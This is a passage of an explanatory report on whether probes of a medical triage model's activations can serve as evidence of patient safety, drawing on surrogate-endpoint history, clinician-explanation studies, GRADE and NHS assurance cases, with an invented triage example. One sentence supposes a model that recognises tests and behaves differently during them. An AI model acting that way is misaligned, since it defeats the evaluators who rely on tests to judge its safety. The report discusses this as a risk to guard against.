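The trial tested this in people who had survived a heart attack. It first identified patients whose extra beats were suppressed by a drug, then randomly assigned only those patients to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of 10 months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on a drug and 16 on placebo.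 The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and could not explain the extra deaths.

The drugs had reduced the surrogate, extra beats, as doctors intended, so a weak effect on extra beats can't explain the result. A developer could make the same mistake by steering a triage model to strengthen its internal hazard signal, then assuming that patients would be safer.

People still disagree about the wider lesson. The philosopher Bennett Holman blames sponsorship bias and doesn't think the case proves that statistical evidence is better than evidence about mechanisms. Either way, a reviewer of a probe has reason to be careful, since the company selling the product will usually have chosen the probe. Evidence against a surrogate, like evidence for one, applies to a particular context of use. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the trial's result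 too broadly, to patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial had not studied.

### What makes a surrogate valid

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out. A test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the patient outcome. This requires the surrogate to predict the outcome, and the treatment's effect on the surrogate to change the average risk. The most demanding criterion is that the surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means

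P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

where T is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received should tell us nothing more about the risk.

Suppose a health system compares two versions of a triage assistant, each on 1,000 emergencies. S is whether a probe detects the emergency in the assistant's activations, and T is whether the patient comes to serious harm. The probe detects more emergencies in the new version, but the new version also writes longer replies, and some patients stop reading before the sentence that tells them to go to hospital.

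| | Old version | New version, if Prentice's criterion held | New version, actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies detected | 800 | 950 | 950 |
| Harmed among these | 16 (2%) | 19 (2%) | 38 (4%) |
| Emergencies not detected | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmed among these | 20 (10%) | 5 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Total harmed | 36 | 24 | 43 |

Within each version, patients whose emergencies the probe detected had better outcomes than patients whose emergencies it missed. A developer could truthfully report that correlation, yet the version with the better probe result harmed more patients. The criterion fails because the risk for patients with detected emergencies differs between versions, at 2% in one and 4% in the other.

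*Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* gives several reasons why a correlated marker can mislead in this way. The marker may not be on the path by which the disease harms the patient, or the treatment may have other effects that the marker misses. Similarly, a language model may not use the information that the probe reads, and an update may also change the tone or length of the model's replies.

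Prentice's main criterion is also hard to confirm, because a trial that finds no remaining effect of treatment may have been too small. Even meeting all the criteria doesn't prove that the treatment improves the outcome by changing the surrogate. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. With a triage assistant, for example, patients who write clearly might make emergencies easier to detect and might also get to hospital quickly anyway.

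Statisticians therefore prefer to compare many trials. For each trial they calculate α, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and β, its effect on the outcome, and test how well α predicts β across trials. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that α explains. It can be low even when the surrogate predicts outcomes well among individual patients, and Weir and Taylor quote UK guidance that a patient-level association is not sufficient. Statisticians can also use the same data to calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that would justify predicting a benefit to patients.

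Blood pressure passes this test. In an analysis of 123 trials of blood-pressure drugs with 613,815 participants, described by Manyara and colleagues, the more a drug lowered systolic pressure, the more it reduced strokes, heart failure and deaths. However, the benefits for some diseases differed between classes of drug. Manyara and colleagues also want more evidence before anyone relies on blood pressure to judge renal denervation, a procedure that lowers it by disabling nerves around the kidneys. Similarly, a developer who had validated a probe across updates to one model would need more evidence before relying on it in a different model.

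Many surrogates in regular use do worse. In a review of cancer trials that Manyara and colleagues cite, treatment effects on the surrogate had a correlation of 0.7 or less with treatment effects on survival for 52% of surrogates, and the correlation reached 0.85 for only 23%.

### The "reasonably likely" standard

Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before it is fully validated. Under accelerated approval, FDA can approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug affects a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. The company usually has to confirm the benefit in later trials, and FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail to do so. The route covers only drugs and biological products, so a developer of diagnostic or triage software can't use it. But a regulator might set similar conditions for accepting weaker evidence about such software.

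A probe would struggle to meet even this lower standard today. *Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of support for a surrogate, taken from international guidelines: a plausible biological link, studies in which the surrogate predicts the outcome, and trials in which a treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the outcome. The triage probe on Qwen has a plausible link to patient safety, but no patient data from either studies or trials.

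The reason for accepting surrogates early is also weaker for many AI products. A trial may take years to measure survival in patients with a slow-growing cancer, but the harm from a missed heart attack usually appears within days. Such harms are rare, but the developer of a triage product can overcome that by including more patients in the study.

### From activations to patients

For an internal measurement to predict outcomes, every link between the model and the patient has to hold.

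| Link | How it can break | Example in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Activations to output | The model does not use the information that the probe reads | The activations differ for an overdose, but the reply suggests a routine appointment |
| Output to clinician's decision | The clinician overlooks good advice or follows bad advice | A nurse who has read 31 false alarms approves the next draft too quickly |
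| Decision to treatment | The patient cannot or will not get the care | The nurse phones, but nobody answers |
| Treatment to patient outcome | Treatment comes too late, does not work or causes harm | The patient reaches hospital after lasting damage to the heart |

An alarm's benefit shrinks at each step between detecting an error and preventing harm. The hypothetical triage assistant misses 20 emergencies a month, and its alarm catches 16 of them. Suppose nurses correct the advice in 12 of those 16 cases, 9 of the 12 patients go straight to hospital, and prompt treatment prevents serious harm in 3. If the later steps succeeded at the same rates, an alarm that caught all 20 emergencies would prevent serious harm in fewer than four patients a month. The developer might help more people by making it easier for nurses to reach patients by phone than by improving the alarm.

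The alarm can also do harm. It flags 499 messages a month that are not missed emergencies. If nurses unnecessarily sent 2% of those patients to hospital, that would add about 10 trips a month.

Better advice may also have no effect on patient outcomes. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, cite systems in real use that did not change outcomes because clinicians rejected any recommendation they disagreed with.

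### Whether explanations help clinicians notice errors

Developers often offer explanations to improve clinicians' decisions. A clinician who can see why a model reached its answer should, in theory, follow good advice and reject bad advice.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test of this idea, which an expert group convened by the MHRA considered. Eight clinicians judged whether ten synthetic patients had a high or low risk of a heart attack. They then saw a neural network's answer, its confidence and a LIME explanation of which features mattered most. In five of the six cases where they had disagreed with the network, they switched to its answer. Their overall accuracy improved, but they also adopted a wrong diagnosis from the network. The regulators in the group saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency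 to trust a machine too readily.

All eight said the explanations made them more confident. But no comparison group saw the answers without explanations, so the pilot can't show whether the explanations or the advice itself had this effect. The pilot also used LIME, so it didn't test an internal measurement. In an earlier workshop, the network was 97% confident about both a patient it classified correctly and one it misclassified, so its confidence would not have helped anyone tell the correct classification from the error.

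Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which included the missing comparison group. They asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The AI predictions came from either a standard model or models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw X-rays highlighted to explain the predictions.

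The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. The biased models lowered this by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them. That difference was not statistically significant, and its confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations may have helped modestly, but they did not restore the clinicians' unaided accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that was responding to the patient's age. Its explanation highlighted bones instead of lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

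More recent studies give mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad saliency map added. SmoothGrad averages the model's gradients over noisy copies of an image, so these maps are internal measurements. The prediction improved accuracy, but adding the map made no significant further difference.

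Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a larger benefit from written explanations, which are model outputs. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning diagnosed the cases more accurately than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation.

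| Study and AI advice | Change in accuracy with advice alone | Change with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Neurosurgeons reading brain scans | +5.2 points | +6.0 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | +5.0 points | +12.2 points |

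Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct its errors, but their other results don't support this well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. GPT-4 was also right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% otherwise. When the researchers looked only at cases where its accuracy was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

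Supporting evidence can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that cites its sources. The accuracy of 46 dermatology physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of this difference.

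Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. Only two of the 45 studies in their review took place in real clinical settings, so little of this evidence comes from clinicians treating patients.

A developer who wants to show a nurse the reasons for an alarm should therefore test the display as a separate part of the product. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a useful control, in which clinicians unknowingly received scrambled explanations. Like a random direction in a steering test, this control can show whether any explanation would have the same effect as the real one.

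Nurses also need to see wrong advice during the test, after a realistic run of correct advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but some later ones were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

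### The missing study

None of the studies of internal measurements described so far followed patients to find out whether the measurement predicted benefit or harm from using the model. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* comes closest because its model predicted deaths, which are a patient outcome, but the study cannot show whether fewer patients would die if doctors used the model.

To validate a probe as a surrogate, researchers would need to compare many versions of a product, as the blood-pressure analysis compared many trials. For the triage assistant, they might compare one reference version with 20 others that have different underlying models, instructions or updates. The versions' probe results would have to differ, or the study could not show whether a better result means less harm. But researchers can't give patients a version they know to be dangerous, so each version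 would first have to pass the ordinary tests of its replies, and the practices would keep their usual safeguards. The tests would also exclude the worst versions, where a probe might be most informative.

The researchers would publish the measurement procedure before enrolling any patients. Raw probe scores from different models aren't comparable, so the procedure would fix the training cases, the rules for choosing the layer and token, and a common set of test cases. Each version's result could be the share of emergencies its probe detects when the cut-off is set to flag 5% of non-emergency messages.

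Researchers would then randomly assign each patient to one version for the whole study and follow hospital, ambulance and death records for 30 days after each message. Two clinicians would judge whether the patient had suffered serious harm that faster care would probably have prevented, and a third would settle disagreements. None of the three would know which version the patient had used or its probe result. They would also review a random sample of uneventful cases for harms the records missed, and count unnecessary hospital visits.

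The researchers would compare each of the 20 versions with the reference version to see how the difference in probe results relates to the difference in harm. They could fit this relationship on 19 versions, use it to predict the harm from the twentieth, and repeat with each version left out in turn. They should make the same predictions from ordinary tests of the replies. If these tests predict harm equally well, the probe adds nothing as a surrogate.

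### How many patients the study needs

The simplest calculation is for a single version that harms nobody. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, n is 2,995, which was rounded to 3,000 emergencies earlier. If one harm occurs, researchers need about 4,750 cases to rule out the same rate, and if two occur, about 6,300.

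The sample must include only cases in which the harm could happen. The 12 practices in the triage example receive 3,000 messages in about nine days, but only 60 of those would be emergencies. Finding no harm in 60 emergencies would rule out only harm rates above about 5%. Collecting 3,000 emergencies would take 15 months.

A safe product can also fail this test by bad luck. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of seeing no harm in 3,000 emergencies is only 22%. Missing records can let an unsafe product pass. If researchers lose track of 30 of the 3,000 patients and three of those were harmed, the correct upper bound is about 2.6 per 1,000, not 1.

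An upper bound doesn't show whether the product is better than ordinary care, which also has failures. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in 47.1% of decisions about difficult cases. Showing a difference takes far more patients than setting an upper bound. Suppose ordinary care seriously harms 2 in 1,000 patients with emergencies and the assistant halves that. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 23,500 emergencies in each group, which would take the 12 practices almost 20 years.

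The study of 21 versions would need a more common outcome, such as late arrival at hospital. Detecting a fall in late arrivals from 10% to 7% would take about 1,350 emergencies per group, or 28,350 for all 21 versions. Ten health systems of the same size could collect that many in a little over 14 months. Late arrival is itself a surrogate for harm, but the evidence that delay harms people with heart attacks and strokes is much stronger than the evidence linking a probe's readings to harm.

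## Weighing internal, behavioural and outcome evidence together

Internal and behavioural evidence can conflict even when both are sound. A probe on a triage assistant's activations might detect emergencies in new patients' messages that the assistant misses in its replies, or the replies might pass every test while the activations suggest a fault. Outcome evidence that could resolve the conflict is rarely available before release, so a reviewer needs a rule for each combination of internal and behavioural results.

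### When the results agree or disagree

| Internal result | Replies | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Move on to more realistic tests, after checking whether both results rest on the same cases |
| Bad | Good | Ask for new tests of the replies, aimed at the suspected fault |
| Good | Bad | Refuse or restrict the product until the replies improve |
| Bad | Bad | Refuse the product, and use the internal result to look for the cause |

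An internal measurement that suggests a fault matters most when the model's replies look good, because the ordinary tests may have missed the fault. The developer should write down which replies the suspected fault would spoil, then test those on new cases. If the replies fail, the reviewer has a behavioural fault and no longer needs the internal result. If they pass, the reviewer should worry less, but only to the extent that the new test could have detected the fault. Sometimes nobody can build a good test, for example when the model is suspected of recognising tests and behaving differently during them. The reviewer can then limit the harm, for instance by having a nurse read every draft.

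A good internal result doesn't make up for bad replies. If the assistant tells someone who has taken an overdose to book a routine appointment, that reply is dangerous even if a probe could have detected the emergency from the model's activations. The developer could use the probe to build an alarm, but the assistant with the alarm would be a new product that needs its own tests.

A good internal result can be a reason to check how the replies were scored. In the study by Basu and colleagues, for example, the initial keyword search missed many replies that gave urgent advice.

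### A calculation with two tests

How much should a second good result reassure a reviewer who already has one? A likelihood ratio helps to answer this. Here it is the chance that a dangerous product gets a given result, divided by the chance that an acceptable product gets it. The reviewer multiplies the odds of danger by this ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

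The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 20% of triage assistants miss too many emergencies, so the odds that a given assistant does are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Passing a test of its replies has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers the odds to 0.05 and the probability to 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. Passing an internal test has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the two tests are independent, passing both lowers the odds to 0.025 and the probability to 2.4%.

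The same calculation is easier to follow with 10,000 products. Suppose the test of the replies passes 18% of dangerous products and 90% of acceptable ones. Suppose also that the internal test passes 40% of dangerous products and 80% of acceptable ones.

| | Dangerous | Acceptable | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 2,000 | 8,000 | 20% |
| Passed the test of the replies | 360 | 7,200 | 4.8% |
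| Passed both, if the tests are independent | 144 | 5,760 | 2.4% |
| Passed both, if they share the same vignettes | 288 | 5,760 | 4.8% |

The last row shows what can happen when both tests use the same written cases. The 360 dangerous products may have passed the first test because the vignettes describe emergencies in textbook language. That language also makes the emergencies easy for a probe to detect, so 80% of these products pass the internal test instead of 40%, and the second pass adds no evidence of safety. The developer could still truthfully report a likelihood ratio of 0.5, because 800 of all 2,000 dangerous products, or 40%, pass the internal test. But the relevant ratio is the one among products that have already passed the first test.

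Real tests will often fall between these two rows. A developer can make them more independent by running the internal test on messages from real patients, or at least on cases written by different people.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a paper on how to argue that a system is safe, makes both points in general terms. Evidence has weight only if it helps distinguish a claim from its opposite, and claims that depend on each other need a joint model, such as a network of conditional probabilities. Nobody has the data for such a model here, because estimating the ratios would take many products whose true rate of missed emergencies is known. A reviewer should therefore distrust any file that puts a precise probability on safety. The calculation is more useful for raising questions, such as how a dangerous product could have passed both tests.

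### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

The invented figures also cover cases where independent tests disagree. A product that passes the test of its replies has a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, and failing the internal test raises that to 13%. More testing makes sense at that level, but the risk is too low to justify refusal. A product that fails the test of its replies has a 67% chance of being dangerous, and passing the internal test lowers that to 51%, which is still far too high.

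After good replies, a bad internal result raises the chance by about 8 percentage points, while a good one lowers it by about 2. The size of this difference depends on the numbers chosen. Passing an internal test that almost every dangerous product fails would be much more reassuring, but no one has validated such a test for a medical model. A bad result also suggests a specific failure that somebody can try to reproduce, whereas a good one may only mean that one method found nothing in the cases it was given.

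Cancer researchers already treat evidence about mechanisms this way. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies chemicals and other agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Under its *Preamble 2019* (2019), strong evidence that an agent behaves like known carcinogens, for example by damaging DNA, can be enough to classify it as "possibly carcinogenic" even when studies of people and animals are weak. IARC usually treats negative results on mechanisms as "inadequate" evidence.

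Mechanistic evidence can lower an agent's IARC classification only in narrow circumstances, mainly when it shows that the agent causes tumours in animals through a mechanism that does not operate in humans. IARC may then classify the agent as "not classifiable", which it stresses is "not a determination of non-carcinogenicity or overall safety".

The agency also looks for other findings to support evidence of oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, because many substances that don't cause cancer produce it. A reviewer who finds a worrying feature in a model should similarly check how often acceptable models contain it. The agency calls mechanistic evidence strong only when several kinds of experiment give consistent results, a standard that one autoencoder entry would not meet.

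The comparison is limited because IARC identifies hazards and doesn't decide what people may sell. A regulator who keeps a useful product off the market can also harm patients, so a bad internal result should normally lead to a test before any refusal.

### The burden on developers who look inside

Developers have a reason not to take internal measurements if good results bring little benefit and bad ones cause delays. For example, two triage assistants could have the same hidden fault. If only one developer examines the activations and finds a warning, that developer has to run more tests, while the other sells its product sooner.

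Drug companies once faced the same incentive with genetic tests that help predict how patients respond to a drug. Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reports that most large companies had seen this research as very risky because it could shrink a drug's market by identifying patients who would not benefit or might be harmed. FDA's *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2005) acknowledges that companies had been reluctant to run such tests during drug development because they didn't know how the agency would use the results.

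The agency responded by sorting results according to how well researchers understood them. Companies had to submit results from well-established tests and any results they used to make decisions in a trial, such as which patients to include. Submitting exploratory results was voluntary, and according to Pink Sheet the agency promised not to use them for regulatory purposes. FDA issued a draft in 2023 to replace this guidance, and RAPS reports that Pfizer and an industry group objected to requiring companies to submit exploratory results, since these often lack validation.

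A similar division could work for AI. Developers could keep exploratory probe results in their own files, but would have to disclose any result they use to support a safety claim or to choose between versions of the product. They would also have to disclose any fault that a test of the model's replies confirms, because no regulator could reasonably promise to ignore such a fault.

Regulators could also spread the burden, although the developer that finds a fault would still bear it first. Once one developer has confirmed that its assistant gives less urgent advice to patients with a certain kind of insurance, the regulator can ask every developer of a triage assistant to run the same comparison. The comparison doesn't require access to activations, so developers that never examined their models' internals would have to run it too.

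### How GRADE treats indirect evidence

Guideline panels use GRADE to rate their certainty about a treatment's effects, from high to very low. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how to handle evidence that doesn't quite match the question. A panel first specifies the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome of interest. It then judges whether any mismatch with the available studies is likely to change the size of the effect, and lowers its rating if so.

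Differences between patients often don't matter much, but surrogate outcomes usually do. Guyatt and colleagues would lower the rating by two levels if a trial in people with kidney failure measured only blood calcium and phosphate when the outcome of interest was fractures. Bone density predicts fractures better, so using it might lower the rating by only one level.

Under GRADE, evidence from a randomised trial normally starts at high certainty. If a trial compared two versions of a triage assistant and measured only a probe's readings, a panel would probably lower the rating two levels, to low, because many steps separate the readings from harm to patients. Using vignettes instead of real messages could reduce it to very low. If the trial measured late arrival at hospital instead, the panel might lower the rating one level. These ratings apply GRADE loosely, because it is for evidence about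 the effects of treatments, and most internal measurements do not compare treatments.

Indirect evidence still has value under GRADE. Guyatt and colleagues consider even very uncertain evidence better than none, and they accept indirect evidence more readily when it concerns harm. Trials in a rare disease are often too small to measure a drug's side effects, but the same drug may have been tested in thousands of people with other conditions. Its side effects are probably similar whatever the illness, so a panel may lower the evidence rating by only one level or not at all. The panel would be less willing to assume that the benefits are similar too.

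Laboratory evidence can outweigh trials. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from COVID-19. Laboratory tests later showed that the antibodies were much worse at neutralising new variants of the virus. A World Health Organization panel strongly recommended against the treatments, although nobody had run trials against those variants. The original trials were still sound, but they had become very indirect evidence about patients infected with the new variants.

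Good outcome evidence for a triage assistant should normally outweigh a worrying probe result, just as a trial outweighs a theory. But that evidence applies only to the model version and the patients in the study. If an internal measurement shows a large change in the model or the patients, that could be a good reason to stop relying on the old results until someone has repeated the tests.

### Assurance cases

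An assurance case sets out how this evidence supports a decision. ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025), a technical specification, defines it as a structured argument for demonstrating confidence that a system has a critical property, such as safety. The developer starts with a top goal and states the system and setting it applies to. They then choose a strategy for breaking the goal into smaller ones, explain why that strategy is reasonable, and continue until evidence can support each goal directly. ISO requires the argument as well as the evidence because readers can't tell what a test result is supposed to prove without it.

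The role of an internal measurement in a safety case depends on how it combines with the other evidence. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes two types of argument. In an alternative argument, each piece of evidence independently supports the same claim, as when engineers both test a program and prove mathematically that it is correct. If one piece fails, the other still provides some support. In a complementary argument, each piece covers a different part of the claim, such as a single hazard, so the claim needs all of them.

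A probe result that supports other evidence of good replies belongs in an alternative argument. An alarm that catches missed emergencies belongs in a complementary argument if the product isn't safe enough without it. A reviewer can check which applies by removing the internal measurement and rereading the case. If the conclusion no longer follows, the case depends on the measurement, which must then meet the high standard of proof required for that role.

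Complementary arguments are also weaker than their individual claims suggest. When the claims are independent, *Assurance 2.0* multiplies the confidence in each to get the confidence in the top goal, so five claims at 95% each give 77%. Adding a sixth claim about the model's internals can't raise that figure. Confidence in the whole case also can't exceed confidence in its weakest claim, much as under the minimum rule of Konrad and colleagues.

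Each piece of evidence needs a threshold and a reason for that threshold. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, propose a file format that records both and opens a repair task whenever a result misses its threshold. Their software also runs "probes", but these monitor things such as data files and computer hardware, not model activations.

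### The NHS standards and the explainability framework

The National Health Service (NHS) in England already uses assurance cases for software. The standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their products. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that both must appoint a clinical safety officer, a senior registered clinician, and keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how it might hurt patients, and what controls reduce the risk. The clinical safety case then sets out the argument that the system is safe for release. A general practice can ask for the manufacturer's documents, but it must itself assess how it will use the product.

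The current versions of the clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says they don't adequately address AI. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" them, and newer legislation will probably make future versions binding, including on suppliers. NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date for comments on the review.

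*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, November 2025) proposes filling part of this gap with the Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF). The framework has five checkpoints, each adding explanations to an existing file, so it requires no new documents.

| Checkpoint | Explanations | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Which features matter most overall, signs of bias | Hazard log |
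| Validation | Explanations of individual cases | Clinical risk management file |
| Clinical evaluation | Heat maps and other displays, reviewed by clinicians | Clinical evaluation report |
| Risk control | A summary linking the findings to the safety argument | Clinical safety case |
| Monitoring | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

Many of the methods the framework suggests, including LIME and the general version of SHAP, don't produce internal measurements. For language models, the framework also accepts summaries of the model's written reasoning. Gradient-based heat maps do use the model's internals, as do attention displays, which show how strongly a model links different words.

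Gigiu illustrates the framework with a simulated warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP scores suggested that the model relied too much on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The safety officer would record this as a hazard, because the model might miss unusual cases. After the model was retrained with more data, its new SHAP scores looked more balanced and its LIME explanations seemed medically sensible. Both went into the safety case.

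The example shows that these outputs fit into NHS paperwork, and its first step is a good use of them. The second step is a mistake, because the hazard was missed sepsis but the evidence that it had been fixed was a better-looking explanation. Gigiu doesn't report whether the retrained model missed fewer cases. A reviewer should keep the hazard open until the retrained model has been tested on patients with unusual symptoms.

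Gigiu calls explanations "corroborative rather than conclusive" and says they should not replace tests of performance, bias and safety. The framework has not been tried in a working NHS service, sets no thresholds, and has no rule for what to do when an explanation and the model's performance conflict. Gigiu suggests starting with lower-risk products, such as triage tools, but a triage tool that tells patients whether to go to hospital would be near the top of the FDA's proposed risk grid.

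### An assurance case for the triage assistant

The top goal in the invented triage assistant's safety case is to show that version 3.2, with its alarm, is safe enough to draft replies for adults at the 12 practices while the practices keep their existing safeguards. Before testing, the developer and the practices agreed that at most 5% of emergencies could receive advice that isn't urgent enough. Physicians then reviewed 35,000 messages, including 700 emergencies.

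| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drafts recognise most emergencies | They missed 70 of 700 |
| The alarm catches most of those misses | It caught 63 of 70, and flagged 4% of other messages |
| Nurses correct the drafts | In a rehearsal, they corrected 47 of the 63 |
| Advice does not depend on insurance | 400 new pairs of messages, identical except for the insurance |
| Patients come to no more harm than before | None yet |

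After the nurses' corrections, 23 of the 700 emergencies (3.3%) would still receive the wrong advice. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 4.9%, just below the limit. Without the alarm, 10% would receive the wrong advice, so the case depends on the alarm.

The developer submits five internal items.

**The alarm's results are acceptable evidence.** The alarm is part of the product, and the developer tested it on real messages with a fixed cut-off. It also beat a text classifier that raised the same number of alarms and caught 49 of the 70 emergencies. The alarm caught 18 emergencies that the classifier missed, while the classifier caught 4 that the alarm missed. A difference this large would rarely occur by chance.

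The reviewer rejects the developer's claim that an AUROC of 0.98 on written vignettes is independent support for the drafts, because the developer used the same vignettes to test the replies. The reviewer would reconsider if the developer repeated the test on the patients' messages and compared the result with that of a classifier that uses only the text.

**The reviewer accepts as a warning an autoencoder entry that responds to insurance.** It led the developer to a fault in version 3.1, which gave less urgent advice to patients on Medicaid. In version 3.2, the advice differs in 20 of the 400 new pairs, and the Medicaid patient gets the less urgent advice in 11 of them. This result rules out a difference of more than about 3 percentage points. The developer also reports that the entry is no longer active, but the reviewer gives this no weight because retraining may have moved the information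 elsewhere in the model.

The developer searched for features linked to ethnicity, found none, and says this shows that the assistant treats ethnic groups equally. The reviewer does not accept this evidence, because the search may have missed such a feature, and asks for paired messages, as in the insurance case.

The highlighted words that explain each alarm to the nurse should not be accepted as a safeguard. The nurses liked them, but the rehearsal didn't compare nurses who saw the highlights with nurses who didn't. The developer may keep the display if testing shows that it does no harm.

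The table lists no evidence for its last claim, and none of the internal items can support it. The reviewer therefore approves a limited introduction in which a nurse reads every draft before it is sent and the practices record late arrivals at hospital. Once those records exist, the developer can ask for the nurse's check to be lifted.

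## Keeping the evidence valid after release

The reviewer approved version 3.2 of the invented triage assistant for English-speaking adults at 12 practices. Within a year, the developer might retrain the model, compress it to save money, rewrite its instructions, or sell it to a practice whose patients write in Spanish. The alarm might still work after any of these changes, but the evidence in the file would describe the earlier product or patients, so someone would have to check the alarm again.

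### Changes that void a measurement

New model weights can break a probe even when the model's replies stay the same, as rescaling one unit did in the toy network. A probe may well still work after a small update, but the updated model may also miss different emergencies, and the alarm has to catch the ones the model misses.

Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely (quantisation) so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The rounding changes the activations slightly. Suppose it lowers every probe score by 0.05. The AUROC stays the same, because the cases keep their order. But if the cut-off is 0.50, emergencies that used to score between 0.50 and 0.55 no longer set off the alarm. A developer who rechecked only the AUROC wouldn't notice these missed emergencies.

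The effect of a new prompt or retrieved document depends on where the text goes. In most current language models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so new instructions placed before the patient's message change the activations the probe reads at the end of it. A document inserted after the message can't change those activations, but it can change the reply, so the assistant could start missing different emergencies while the probe's scores stayed the same.

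| Change | Check before relying on the alarm again |
|---|---|
| New weights | Refit the probe if necessary, then repeat the full test on new messages |
| Compression | Run the same messages through both versions and count the alarms and replies that change |
| New instructions or documents | Make the same comparison in the complete product |
| Another language | Test real messages in that language, labelled by clinicians who speak it |
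| Another population | Label a local sample, report each patient group separately and recalculate the alarm rate |

Comparing the assistant's advice before and after compression or new instructions takes fairly little work. The assistant gives one of four levels of advice, so software can count the changes, and physicians need to judge only the messages whose result changed. The comparison set should consist largely of emergencies, because only 2% of ordinary messages describe one.

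### Evidence from another language

*Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that answer medical questions well in English also do so in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. Its 12 questions, written in both languages, covered malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. One described a child with malaria who couldn't drink, which is an emergency. Another asked whether a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months could stop treatment, which would be dangerous. Two Hausa speakers scored the answers against Nigerian national guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one.

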